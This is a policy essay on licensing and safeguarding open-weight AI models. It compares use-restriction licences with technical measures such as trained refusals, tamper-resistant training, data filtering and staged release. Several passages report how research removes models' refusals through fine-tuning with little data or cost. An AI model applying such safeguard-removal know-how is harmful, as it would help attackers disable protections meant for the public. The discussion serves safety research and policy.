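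404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that in May 2025 Civitai banned models that imitate real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new legislation. The threat of losing card payments seems to have prompted a ban that the licences on the underlying image models had not.

404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes an organised effort by users to copy the banned files from Civitai to Hugging Face before they disappeared. Hugging Face's own content policy already forbade sexual material made without consent, but when Transformer sent it links to some of the sexual models, the company removed only some of them and left the main uploaders' accounts open. A licence breach would have given the company a second reason to act.

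The problem continued into 2026. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* covers an audit by the non-profit AI Forensics, which asked nine of the site's top image-editing models to undress an AI-generated woman, and seven did so. The auditors also set up a decoy image editor on Hugging Face that collected requests without producing pictures. It received 1,081 requests in a week. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 6.7% of the sexual ones targeted a minor.

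## What do use restrictions cost, and who decides what is forbidden?

A use restriction can prevent some harm and still not be worth the burden it imposes. In the inequality rH > C, the burden C includes lawyers' time, abandoned projects and good uses that the licence happens to forbid. A fraudster who ignores the licence bears none of it, so most of it falls on people who obey the terms, such as hospital staff who have to work out what the licence means.

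### Legal review and unclear duties

The voice-cloning clause in the earlier example prevented about $1 million of harm a year. Suppose 4,000 honest businesses consider using the same model each year, and each pays a lawyer $300 for an hour's work to check whether the licence allows its plans. That totals $1.2 million, more than the clause saves. If the lawyers already know the clause from other licences and need only five minutes, the total falls to $100,000. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how unfamiliar wording can make a clause cost more than it saves, even when no single user loses much.

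Some of OpenRAIL's wording is unclear even to a specialist. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Mitchell (2023) asks who may enforce the "enforceable provision" that every distributor must pass on, which the licence doesn't specify. The licence also tells distributors to "require" their users to comply, which might mean sending warnings, going to court or simply copying the terms into a contract. Mitchell thinks he could argue either that distributors have a duty to enforce the terms or that they don't. If Ben used Ana's model to harass somebody, Ana couldn't tell from the licence whether she had to act, or whether the laboratory could sue her for doing nothing.

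Custom commercial terms cause similar trouble. Kimi K2's licence has a rule about displaying the model's name. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, a message to an Open Source Initiative mailing list, Duan (2025) asks whether someone who only cleans a dataset with Kimi and then trains a different model on it counts as using Kimi under that rule. It is also unclear how to count monthly users when the licence allows sublicensing. Duan calls the trend towards modified licences "a quagmire of legal noncompliance". A developer who replaces its use restrictions with a new revenue clause may therefore spare its users very little legal work.

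### Licences that cannot be combined

The GPL forbids anyone who passes on a program from adding restrictions, while OpenRAIL requires anyone who passes on a model to include its use restrictions. A developer who combines GPL code and an OpenRAIL model into a single work can't comply with both, which is why McDuff and colleagues warn that a GPL component may rule out an OpenRAIL licence. MIT-licensed weights don't cause this conflict, because MIT's few conditions are compatible with the GPL.

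Developers can often avoid the problem by keeping the code and the weights separate, as BigCode did with StarCoder. This works best when the program loads the model as a separate file. It is harder when a project distributes everything as one product, and lawyers may disagree about whether the parts form a single work.

Two use-restricting licences can also conflict, though usually less severely. A merged model must normally obey every restriction in both parents' licences. A model that inherits BigScience's ban on medical advice and Llama 2's ban on military use is off limits to both clinics and armies, although neither original developer wanted to exclude both.

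The lists overlap a lot, so a merge won't usually double the number of restrictions. But two clauses on the same subject may not forbid the same thing, so a user has to compare their wording. For example, one licence may ban false information spread to hurt people, while another also bans false information spread for profit.

### Good uses that the terms forbid

BigScience's ban on medical advice applies to careful chatbots as well as careless ones. The 22 restrictions that McDuff and colleagues distilled from existing licences include a narrower version. It allows medical advice from an accredited system or under a medical professional's supervision, and it exempts internal research with independent oversight. Under that wording, Corvo could keep its pharmacy app if a pharmacist reviewed the answers. The narrower clause burdens honest users less, but someone has to decide how much review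 is enough.

BigScience's restriction on law enforcement was aimed at uses such as predicting who will commit a crime. Read literally, it also bars a police unit from using the model to sort seized files for evidence of child abuse. The licence's ban on producing information for asylum procedures likewise stops a refugee charity from using the model to translate a client's statement for an asylum hearing. Both could ask the licensor for permission, but the charity may not get an answer before the hearing.

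The RAIL-A licence, written for finished applications, forbids detecting or inferring a person's age, gender, race, location or health, among other things. This would stop a stalker's tool for finding where a stranger lives. It would also stop a website from estimating visitors' ages to keep children out, and could stop an auditor from checking whether a hiring system treats women worse than men when applicants don't state their gender.

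The wording of a licence can determine whether it allows security testing. As McDuff and colleagues summarise it, StarCoder's licence restricts generating malware "or other content for the purpose of harming electronic systems". If the harmful purpose is a condition for malware too, a researcher may generate a ransomware sample to test an antivirus program. If it is a condition only for "other content", the sample breaches the licence even though nobody intends harm. A broad malware clause could also have delayed Hugging Face's response to its break-in, if the company's lawyers had insisted on reading the licence first.

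No one appears to have published a count of the legitimate projects these clauses have stopped. Many users never see the terms, and the studies that traced licences through the supply chain suggest that those users lose nothing. The cost probably falls mainly on hospitals, public bodies and large companies, whose lawyers do read the terms. Restrictions are also most likely to work on these users, so a developer can't easily raise r without also raising C.

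### Users who choose another model

In April 2025, Willison (2025) wrote that Llama's "janky license" was becoming a liability because Meta now faced serious competition from other open-weight models. He thought the terms were just limiting enough to make some people choose another model. A year later, Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, and its explanation for the choice is the best available evidence of what a large developer thinks it loses by restricting use.

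Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), a post on the company's open-source blog, gives autonomy, control and clarity as the reasons for the change. Autonomy means that developers can build on the model however they see fit. Control means that people can run it privately on their own hardware, but they could already do that with earlier Gemma models, so it explains little. Clarity is the most relevant to C. Google says developers can now build without having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". The company's main announcement, also titled *Gemma 4*, adds that Google listened to feedback from developers.

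Google's customers evidently complained about the old terms, but it is less clear that many of them left. Before Gemma 4 came out, people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants, by Google's count, all under licences that restricted use. The restrictions did not prevent Gemma from becoming popular, though it might have done better without them.

Competition could explain the timing, since many Chinese developers had already moved to MIT or Apache 2.0. Google also gains when people use Gemma. It worked with its Pixel team and chip makers to run the smaller models on phones, where more apps built on Gemma help sell devices. The largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Google may have thought the misuse risk was too small to justify a list of forbidden uses. It may also have doubted that it could enforce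 the old terms. Google doesn't mention any of these possible reasons in either announcement, or say what it now expects to happen with the uses it used to forbid.

If users do leave, the restriction prevents less harm too, because some of them will put a rival model to the forbidden use.

### The Free Software Foundation's objection

In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation's licensing and compliance manager published a statement calling RAIL licences nonfree and unethical. Its central claim, according to a summary reposted in *RAIL* (wxie, 2026), is that any licence that denies users their freedom, including RAIL, is unethical "by definition".

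In the longer passages that Slashdot quotes, the foundation argues, among other things, that RAIL doesn't require developers to supply what users need to control a machine-learning system, such as the training data, training settings and source code. A developer can therefore publish a model under a licence with a reassuring name while keeping its users dependent. The foundation thinks the moral language helps market such models.

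This criticism is accurate, but the MIT and Apache 2.0 licenses don't require developers to supply those things either. DeepSeek's R1 has no use restrictions, and users still can't rebuild it from the weights. The argument applies better to open-weight releases in general than to clauses that forbid harmful uses.

The foundation also argues that a ban keeps people from using a program for the common good. The refugee charity and the police unit are good examples of this. The foundation would rather fight injustice by publishing more free software, using strong copyleft licences and giving copyrights to organisations that can afford to enforce them. People could then work together on tools that pose fewer moral dangers. But more free software wouldn't do much for a woman whose classmates have made sexual images of her with a free image generator.

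RAIL is nonfree by the foundation's definition because it takes away freedom zero, but the two sides disagree about whether taking away freedom zero is always unethical. On a related point, the foundation accepts that a nonfree machine-learning system may have valid moral reasons for withholding training data, such as people's privacy, according to *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum. If protecting patients can justify withholding their records, a supporter of RAIL can ask why protecting other people could never justify restricting how a model is used.

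The strongest answer from defenders of use restrictions is that freedom zero was a judgement about software whose misuse was limited. For nearly all the programs Stallman had in mind, H was small, existing laws covered the worst acts, and a blanket rule against use restrictions saved people from judging each program separately. That rule may be a bad one for a model that can plan an attack on a company's network.

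That answer is enough to reject an absolute ban on restrictions, but it gives less support to existing licences, because r is close to zero for the criminals and states that make H large. Stallman would also reply that he was objecting to the maker's power over users, which doesn't become more acceptable when the tool is stronger.

### Whose rules?

Slashdot's *FSF* (2025) reports that the Free Software Foundation, in an earlier review of Llama 3.1's licence, objected that Meta was claiming powers that only democratically elected governments should exercise, through lawmaking. The Open Source Initiative argues more mildly that users should be able to decide how to use a technology without having to deal with another party.

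Private rules are common. Landlords ban pets and employers ban gambling at work without a public vote. People usually accept such rules because, unlike with criminal law, they can avoid them by going elsewhere. For example, someone who dislikes Llama's terms can use DeepSeek's models.

This defence works only while there are good alternatives. If one company had the only model that could read a certain kind of medical scan, its ban on a lawful use would affect patients almost as a law would, but they would have no vote on it. Where good alternatives do exist, wrongdoers can use them too, so a developer's rules are easiest to defend when they prevent the least misuse.

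A licensor gains power from vague terms, because it can decide later what they mean, and from the right to rewrite them. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms, points out that Llama's agreement doesn't describe any way of notifying users when Meta edits its list of forbidden uses. A company that spent a year building a lawful product on Llama could find that Meta had since banned that use. BigScience's list is fairer in this respect because it is fixed.

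### Meta's exception for American national security

Meta's policy bans military use of Llama. In November 2024, the same month Reuters reported on ChatBIT, Meta allowed American defence and national security agencies and their contractors to use the models. Deccan Herald's *Meta AI models to be now used for US military purposes* describes the decision as an exception to the policy.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, gave the company's reasons in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024). He wrote that Meta owed part of its success to American democratic values and wanted to support the security of the United States and its closest allies. He expected a worldwide standard for open models to emerge and thought it should be an American one. The partners included Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Some of the work was routine, such as summarising aircraft maintenance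 documents, but Scale AI was adapting Llama to help national security teams plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities.

The Chinese researchers had also wanted a model that could support operational decisions. Meta called their use unauthorised while permitting much the same use by the Pentagon. One can defend that distinction. Clegg referred to international law and to a declaration on responsible military AI that the United States and many allies had signed, and many people would rather a democracy's army had the technology than China's. But the ban then depends on who the user is, whereas the original wording prohibited military use in general.

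Assaad (2024), in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software*, argues that Meta's decision creates a moral dilemma for everyone who uses Llama. A volunteer who had improved Llama partly because Meta banned military use had no say in the exception. Under Apache 2.0, that volunteer would have known from the start that any army could use the work.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, a government refused to accept a developer's restrictions on the use of its model. The dispute concerned Claude, a closed model, and an ordinary contract, but it raised the same question as a licence does about whether a developer may forbid uses that the law allows.

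Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court's account of the dispute. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Pete Hegseth, the head of the US defence department (now also called the Department of War), told officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

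Hegseth made the designations under two laws, and the courts have so far disagreed about them. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California struck down one in August as unlawful retaliation. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic puts its lost business at billions of dollars, so a developer that insists on a restriction can lose a lot of business.

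The majority in Washington held that the department could reasonably exclude a supplier that insisted on such terms, but did not rule that a company may never set them. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the judges' worry that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised. Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In late November the court had not decided, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought a rehearing likely.

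Advocates of open models saw the dispute as a warning about dependence. In *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, an Interconnects conversation from the week of the designation, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI and policy writer Dean Ball agree that Hegseth was wrong to impose it. Ball calls open weights an "insurance policy" against government control of a technology people will need every day. He says officials abroad already fear that an American president could switch off public services that run on American closed models, and he expects some American companies to start worrying too.

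Ball and Lambert are less sure that anyone will pay for the insurance. Both expected closed models to pull further ahead of open ones over the next few years, and Lambert doubted that a company would give away a model that might one day cost a trillion dollars to make. AISI later found that the gap had not widened by the end of the year, at least in hacking.

Their argument favours permissive licences as well as public weights. A country that runs its tax office on a downloaded model is safe from a remote shutdown, but it still depends on a foreign developer if the licence lets that developer end the agreement or change which uses are forbidden.

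Lambert also mentions the opposite worry, that the Pentagon can take an open model and use it for whatever it wants. Anthropic could refuse to help with mass surveillance because the Pentagon needed its agreement, but the Pentagon can use a model under Apache 2.0 without anyone's agreement. If the law permits surveillance that most people would find abhorrent, a developer's refusal may be one of the few remaining obstacles, and a permissive licence removes it in advance.

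### People who never agreed to anything

A developer who chooses the MIT licence also makes a decision about misuse. Mitchell writes that MIT's terms give every would-be abuser "legal comfort", since the developer has permitted any use of the model. The people whose faces appear in the deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues counted had no say in that decision. Freedom zero protects a model's users, but their misuse harms other people.

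Matthew Garrett, a free-software developer who blogs as mjg59 (2019), raised this problem before large language models were widely used. He warned that the free-software movement could split if it refused to discuss the problem, because some developers would decide that people's life and liberty mattered more than the freedom to use software against them. He didn't claim to have a solution, and he thought any attempt at one might do more harm than good.

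Stallman's supporters can answer that victims do have a say, through the laws their representatives pass. That answer is good where the law works, but weaker where legislators have left a gap, as they had with tools for making sexual deepfakes, and weaker still for someone whose own government is abusing them.

However, victims have little say under OpenRAIL either, since the developer writes the list of forbidden uses and the user accepts it. Mitchell imagines being harassed online by someone using a modified OpenRAIL model, and can't tell from the licence whether he could sue. He suggests a stronger licence that would clearly let people harmed by a forbidden use enforce the terms, and would require developers to pass on reports of suspected violations. A partial precedent is the lawsuit against Vizio by the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that bought the company's televisions.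 It argues that, as a buyer, it can enforce the GPL's requirement to share source code, although it didn't write the software.

Such a licence would be a more serious attempt at responsibility than a list that only the developer can invoke. It would also raise C, because a hospital might face claims from strangers over the meaning of "medical advice". Its lawyers would then have even more reason to choose a model under Apache 2.0.

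### Standard clauses

The shared core of restrictions that McDuff and colleagues propose would reduce some of these drawbacks. They modelled their licence generator on Creative Commons' tool for writers and artists. In the working version, which they described in 2025, users also specify what the licence covers and whether the release is open, proprietary or for research only.

With standard wording, a lawyer who has checked a clause once doesn't need an hour to check it again, and two models with the same core restrictions can be merged without producing a longer list of restrictions. A well-drafted standard could include the exception for supervised medical advice and say plainly that security testing is allowed. A distinct name would also help. *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, the Open Source Initiative's summary of a webinar with several of RAIL's designers, records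 a suggestion to call such models "responsible source" so that nobody mistakes them for open source.

Standard clauses would still conflict with the GPL, and they wouldn't stop users from moving to a permissive model. They also don't settle who should decide what is forbidden. McDuff and colleagues chose the mandatory core by looking at existing licences, so it reflects the concerns of a fairly small group of developers. They acknowledge that standardisation involves value judgements about which behaviour is riskiest. A core list drafted with doctors, police, security researchers and victims of deepfakes would have a better claim to bind strangers than one company's web page, though a weaker one than a law.

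## Can safeguards, staged release or testing do what a licence cannot?

A clause that forbids making malware leaves the model just as able to make it. A developer who doubts that users will obey can instead change what the model can do or which requests it refuses, or control who gets the weights and when. Some of these measures affect criminals as well as law-abiding firms, so they might prevent harms for which a clause's r is close to zero.

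### Refusals trained into the model

Before releasing a chat model, most developers train it to refuse harmful requests. This changes how the model responds, but most of what it learned earlier stays in the weights, and a little more training can make it answer those requests again.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how easily that happens. They altered 21 open-weight models, all with eight billion parameters or fewer, in nine ways, some malicious and others imitating ordinary fine-tuning. They scored each model's answers to dangerous requests from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for a specific and convincing answer. A result counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because an attacker has little use for a much less capable model.

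Every model scored above 0.74 after the alteration that worked best on it. Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores, but by less. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, were about as easy to alter as the small ones.

Removing a model's safeguards takes little effort. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises earlier studies, including one in which about a hundred training examples were enough. In another study, researchers removed a closed model's safeguards through its developer's fine-tuning service. The weakness therefore isn't unique to open weights, although a developer can shut down a fine-tuning service.

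Only one person has to remove a model's refusals, because others can download the modified version. Özcan and colleagues count hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss with the refusals removed, all made within months of its release. Running one takes no more technical skill than running the original.

Refusals may still stop people who don't bother to look for a way around them. In the invented voice-cloning example, criminals caused $19.6 million of harm a year and the licence clause stopped none of them. If a built-in refusal made a fifth of them give up, it would prevent $3.9 million of harm, almost four times what the clause prevented among other users. Nobody knows whether a fifth is realistic. TamperBench can't be used to estimate the share, since it assumes an attacker with the skill and patience to try many approaches.

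### Training that resists tampering

Researchers have tried to make safeguards last longer. One approach simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during safety training and adjusts the weights so that the attack makes little progress. Another scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note that inventors of these methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples in their own tests. When other researchers attack the same kinds of model, the best defences last for several hundred steps, each a small update to the weights.

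Hossain and colleagues applied seven such defences to three models, and none withstood a full-strength attack while leaving the model useful. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' scores on the knowledge test from around 0.4 to below 0.1, but the altered models still answered most of the dangerous requests.

The defences did better against a weak attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. After the researchers tuned it, one defence reduced a Qwen model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. This kind of attack resembles accidental damage from a company fine-tuning on messy data more than deliberate misuse by a criminal. Tamper resistance may therefore help the hospital that weakens its model by accident. It applies to careless users whether or not they have read the licence, but so far it does little to stop deliberate tampering.

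### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

An attacker cannot extract knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without material related to biological threats.

The filter first searched every document for terms on a list and let through those with fewer than two matches. A small classifier then checked the rest and discarded those it classified as risky. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list had flagged, about 8% of the total.

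The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the original question set, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers removed questions that models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On other subjects, the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered model.

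The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant scientific text. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

That is impressive by the field's standards, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. At roughly $5 an hour per processor, in line with the rental prices for GLM-5.3, it would cost about $170. Casper and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet say whether such resistance is a meaningful barrier. An attacker also has to find suitable training text, and nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is.

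An attacker may not need to retrain the model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it without difficulty. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages itself. Adding one of the scrambling methods stopped the models from using supplied passages, but combining the passages with fine-tuning defeated every defence the researchers tried. They point out that a person who can search for the text could also read it without a model's help. This is partly reassuring, but a capable model might explain the text to a reader who couldn't follow it.

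How well filtering works also depends on how the developer does it. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology datasets, but the model still did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. *Deep Ignorance* used smaller models that were not competitive with others of their size, so it can't show that a stricter filter would have worked on gpt-oss.

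In two studies, filtering training data worked better on larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, and found that filtering became more effective as models grew. It still recommends using other safeguards as well. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examined models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Its smallest filtered models, with 8 and 35 million parameters, recovered the missing ability before the first measurement, after computing that would take a modern graphics processor minutes. Larger ones needed a greater share of their original training data to recover. Filtering may therefore be a poor safeguard for small specialised biology models, even though some of the worry about biology concerns these tools.

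How well filtering works depends at least as much on the subject as on the size. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in few documents and fails for behaviour such as producing toxic text, which requires no rare facts. Hacking is a hard case because much of the knowledge needed to attack a program is also needed to defend it. A filter that made GLM-5.3 useless to criminals would probably also have stopped it from finding flaws in Linux.

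Filtering and use restrictions therefore have nearly opposite strengths. A licence clause may persuade a company not to automate unfair decisions, but no filter can remove a model's ability to reject a loan application. Filtering might deprive a would-be bioterrorist of useful help, which a clause almost certainly wouldn't do.

### Dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering virology out of a model's training data also denies that knowledge to vaccine researchers. A developer could train one model with virology for approved laboratories and one without it for everyone else, but each training run of a leading model is very expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a way to get both from a single run. Most of the team works at the research company AE Studio, and two others work at Anthropic.

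A method called GRAM adds a small module to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. The virology module, for example, always learns from training text about virology, while the shared part of the model learns from that text only some of the time. Ordinary text trains the shared part. Most of the specialised knowledge should then end up in the module, which the developer can switch off for some customers or delete before publishing the weights.

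The researchers first tried this on two million children's stories, treating four of the 48 topics as if they were dangerous. They measured success with a compute ratio, where 0.6 on a topic means that the model predicts those stories as well as an ordinary model would after 60% of its training. The ratio was 0.99 for stories about alien encounters, whose module was in place, and 0.61 for stories about a deadline, whose module had been deleted. A separate model trained without any deadline stories scored 0.65, so deleting the module worked about as well as filtering the training data. The model still scored 0.61 on deadline stories mostly because it had learned ordinary English from the other stories.

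A more realistic test used an 800-million-parameter model and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM again matched filtering, and it did better when half the training data had no labels. In that case, the compute ratio on the subjects meant to be removed was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, because a filter lets unlabelled virology through and the whole model learns it. This could help in practice, since no developer can label everything on the internet correctly. In models of up to five billion parameters, the removal became more thorough as the models grew.

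GRAM produced five versions of a model for the cost of training one. This saves money for developers that want to publish a model without virology knowledge and also offer the complete version to vetted customers. A developer that only wants to publish the restricted model gains less, because one filtered training run costs about the same.

Roland and colleagues tested recovery with only half a million tokens of fine-tuning data, while *Deep Ignorance* used about 600 times as much. They expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the missing ability. They have not tested how the later training that turns a model into a chatbot affects the separation. Anthropic describes the results as preliminary, has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless cited the research in a July statement as a promising way to make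 open-weight models safer.

Most developers discover a model's dangerous abilities only after training it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a method for removing them at that stage. It applies to mixture-of-experts models such as GLM-5.3, which consist of many sub-networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. The method adds new experts, moves hazardous knowledge into them and deletes those experts before release. A light round of unlearning then targets what remains in the rest of the model. Outside testers have repeatedly reversed unlearning, so the result will probably last only if the method moves nearly all the hazardous knowledge into the new experts before deleting them.

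### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss for the worst case

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for hacking as well as dangerous biology. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a skilled group that could spend over a million dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

They first trained the model to stop refusing. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model did as well as before on a general science test. They then trained one version for dangerous biology, with access to a web browser, and another for hacking.

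The biology version scored lower than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1. Most of its improvement came from answering questions it used to refuse and from using the browser.

The hacking version hardly improved. The original model had never refused the hacking exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. Without hints, all versions failed every simulated network, often for mundane reasons such as waiting too long for a slow command. Kimi K3 completed a simulated company network less than a year later, so a reassuring test of one model is soon weak evidence about the next.

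OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that the altered model stayed below the company's "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create a known threat. OpenAI then published the weights.

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but not the rival open models it was compared with, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to the danger. But the test may have understated what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, because the researchers had limited training data, used simple tools and didn't try putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. An attacker can also use techniques invented after August 2025.

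Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI judged its model by its own framework, without outside oversight, and against a changing standard. DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks and presented no comparable tests. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release.

A worst-case test is useful because the developer can still keep the weights private if the result is bad, though the test doesn't prevent misuse by itself. A use restriction wouldn't have changed the result, since the imagined attackers would have ignored it.

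### Who gets the weights, and when

A developer can ask people to prove their identity before downloading a model, or approve only certain institutions. This keeps out some wrongdoers, but every approved user can copy the file, as the leak of Meta's first LLaMA showed. If each of 100 recipients has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 20 recipients, it is about 18%. A different hidden fingerprint in each copy could help the developer find out who leaked it and might make recipients more careful, but it wouldn't get the file back.

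Casper and colleagues discuss arrangements that avoid handing over the whole model. In a split deployment, the user runs most of the layers and the developer keeps the rest on its own server, where it can still refuse service. This is slow because every answer requires data to travel back and forth, and attackers have been able to reconstruct withheld parts when they were small. The developer could also encrypt the weights so that they work only with its cooperation, but current methods handle models with tens of millions of parameters, not hundreds of billions. Neither arrangement is an open-weight release in the usual sense, though either could serve as a stage before one.

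When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August 2026, it instead held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards. According to Axios, Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, and acknowledged that it would lose control over how people used or changed the model once the weights were public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models.

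Irregular's tests of the published model showed that the delay did not produce strong refusals. The more plausible benefit is the head start for defenders. In the invented example where a release adds $7 million of harm a year, postponing it by two weeks avoids about $270,000 of harm. The partners could prevent more by finding flaws that the owners of the affected systems fix before the weights are released.

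A delay does very little harm to honest users, who get the whole model after two weeks. A licence that permanently banned security work would have stopped many defenders from using GLM-5.3 at all.

### Controls at hosting companies

Most users of the largest open-weight models depend on a hosting company. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. Even compressed to half a byte each, its parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than the memory of any home computer. A host can filter requests and answers, check who its customers are and close accounts under its own terms of service, whatever the model's licence allows.

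These filters can make a model look safer than it is. Anzen Research, which audited Kimi K3, warns that some of the refusals it recorded came from the hosting provider, not the model. A customer who moves to a less careful host gets the same weights without those refusals. Someone who rents processors and installs the model on them avoids the host's filters.

A model's size protects against misuse only for a while. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point, notes that distillation can produce a small model that keeps much of a large one's performance and runs on modest hardware. If the lag Epoch AI measured for such small models still holds, hosts can delay the spread of a new ability to home computers by at most a year.

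Image generators already run on home computers, so a host like Civitai can do no more than refuse to distribute add-on files for generating likenesses of real people.

Hosting controls also burden lawful users. Their prompts pass through a company that may read them, and filters block some legitimate work, as Hugging Face found after its break-in. A user who can afford the hardware can run an open model instead.

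### The measures beside a use clause

| Measure | Whom it affects | Does it survive redistribution? | What lawful users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use clause | Mainly firms that read the licence | Only if each distributor passes it on | Forbidden but lawful uses; time spent on legal review |
| Trained refusals | Anyone using an unaltered copy | Until someone strips them and shares the result | Some legitimate answers |
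| Tamper-resistant training | Careless users and weak attackers | Partly; determined attackers remove it | Sometimes much of the model's general ability |
| Filtered training data | Everyone, including criminals | Yes, unless someone retrains the model or supplies the text | The filtered subject |
| Deleted module | Everyone who gets the public version | Probably, with the same exceptions | The deleted subject, unless they qualify for the full version |
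| Worst-case test | The developer deciding on release | It doesn't change the file | Nothing if the model passes; the weights if it fails |
| Gated download | People without approval | No, once one copy leaks | Anonymity and quick access |
| Delayed release | Everyone, until the delay ends | It ends with the release | A few weeks of access |
| Hosting controls | That host's customers | No | Some privacy; requests blocked by mistake |

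Several of these measures work better together. A worst-case test can show whether a filter worked, and delaying release gives time to run the test. A use clause can be combined with any of them, and it is the only measure here that addresses an employer who wants to use an ordinary model to reject applicants unfairly.

### Tying openness to tested risk

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose a system for such combinations, in which developers release a model only as openly as its demonstrated safety justifies. AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AISI, would set risk thresholds and publish testing methods. A developer would then make a safety case, which states precisely what is safe about the release, gives the evidence and explains why it supports the claim. More capable models would face stricter conditions, and Özcan and colleagues expect that the weights of some future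 models might go only to verified users for approved purposes. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* likewise proposes restricting access in proportion to risk.

Özcan and colleagues were responding to inconsistent practices among AI developers. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. They admit that those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous than Opus 4, but nobody outside the companies could tell.

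Tiers would distinguish between weak and strong models, unlike OpenRAIL's uniform list. An email sorter could be released under a permissive licence after a brief check. A model with strong biology skills might need filtered data and a worst-case test. For a model like GLM-5.3, whose dangerous skill is also its main attraction, the realistic choices are delaying release for longer or not releasing the weights.

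The thresholds would be hard to set. Small marginal risks can add up over a series of releases, so Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. But an absolute limit would sometimes block a model when an equally capable one can already be downloaded, and honest users would lose access to the blocked model with no gain in safety.

A developer outside the scheme could also undo much of its effect. Amodei wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, but he wrote in Anthropic's July statement that testing would have to be global to be effective and would need China's agreement. Anthropic would benefit from more obstacles for its open competitors, but his point still holds.

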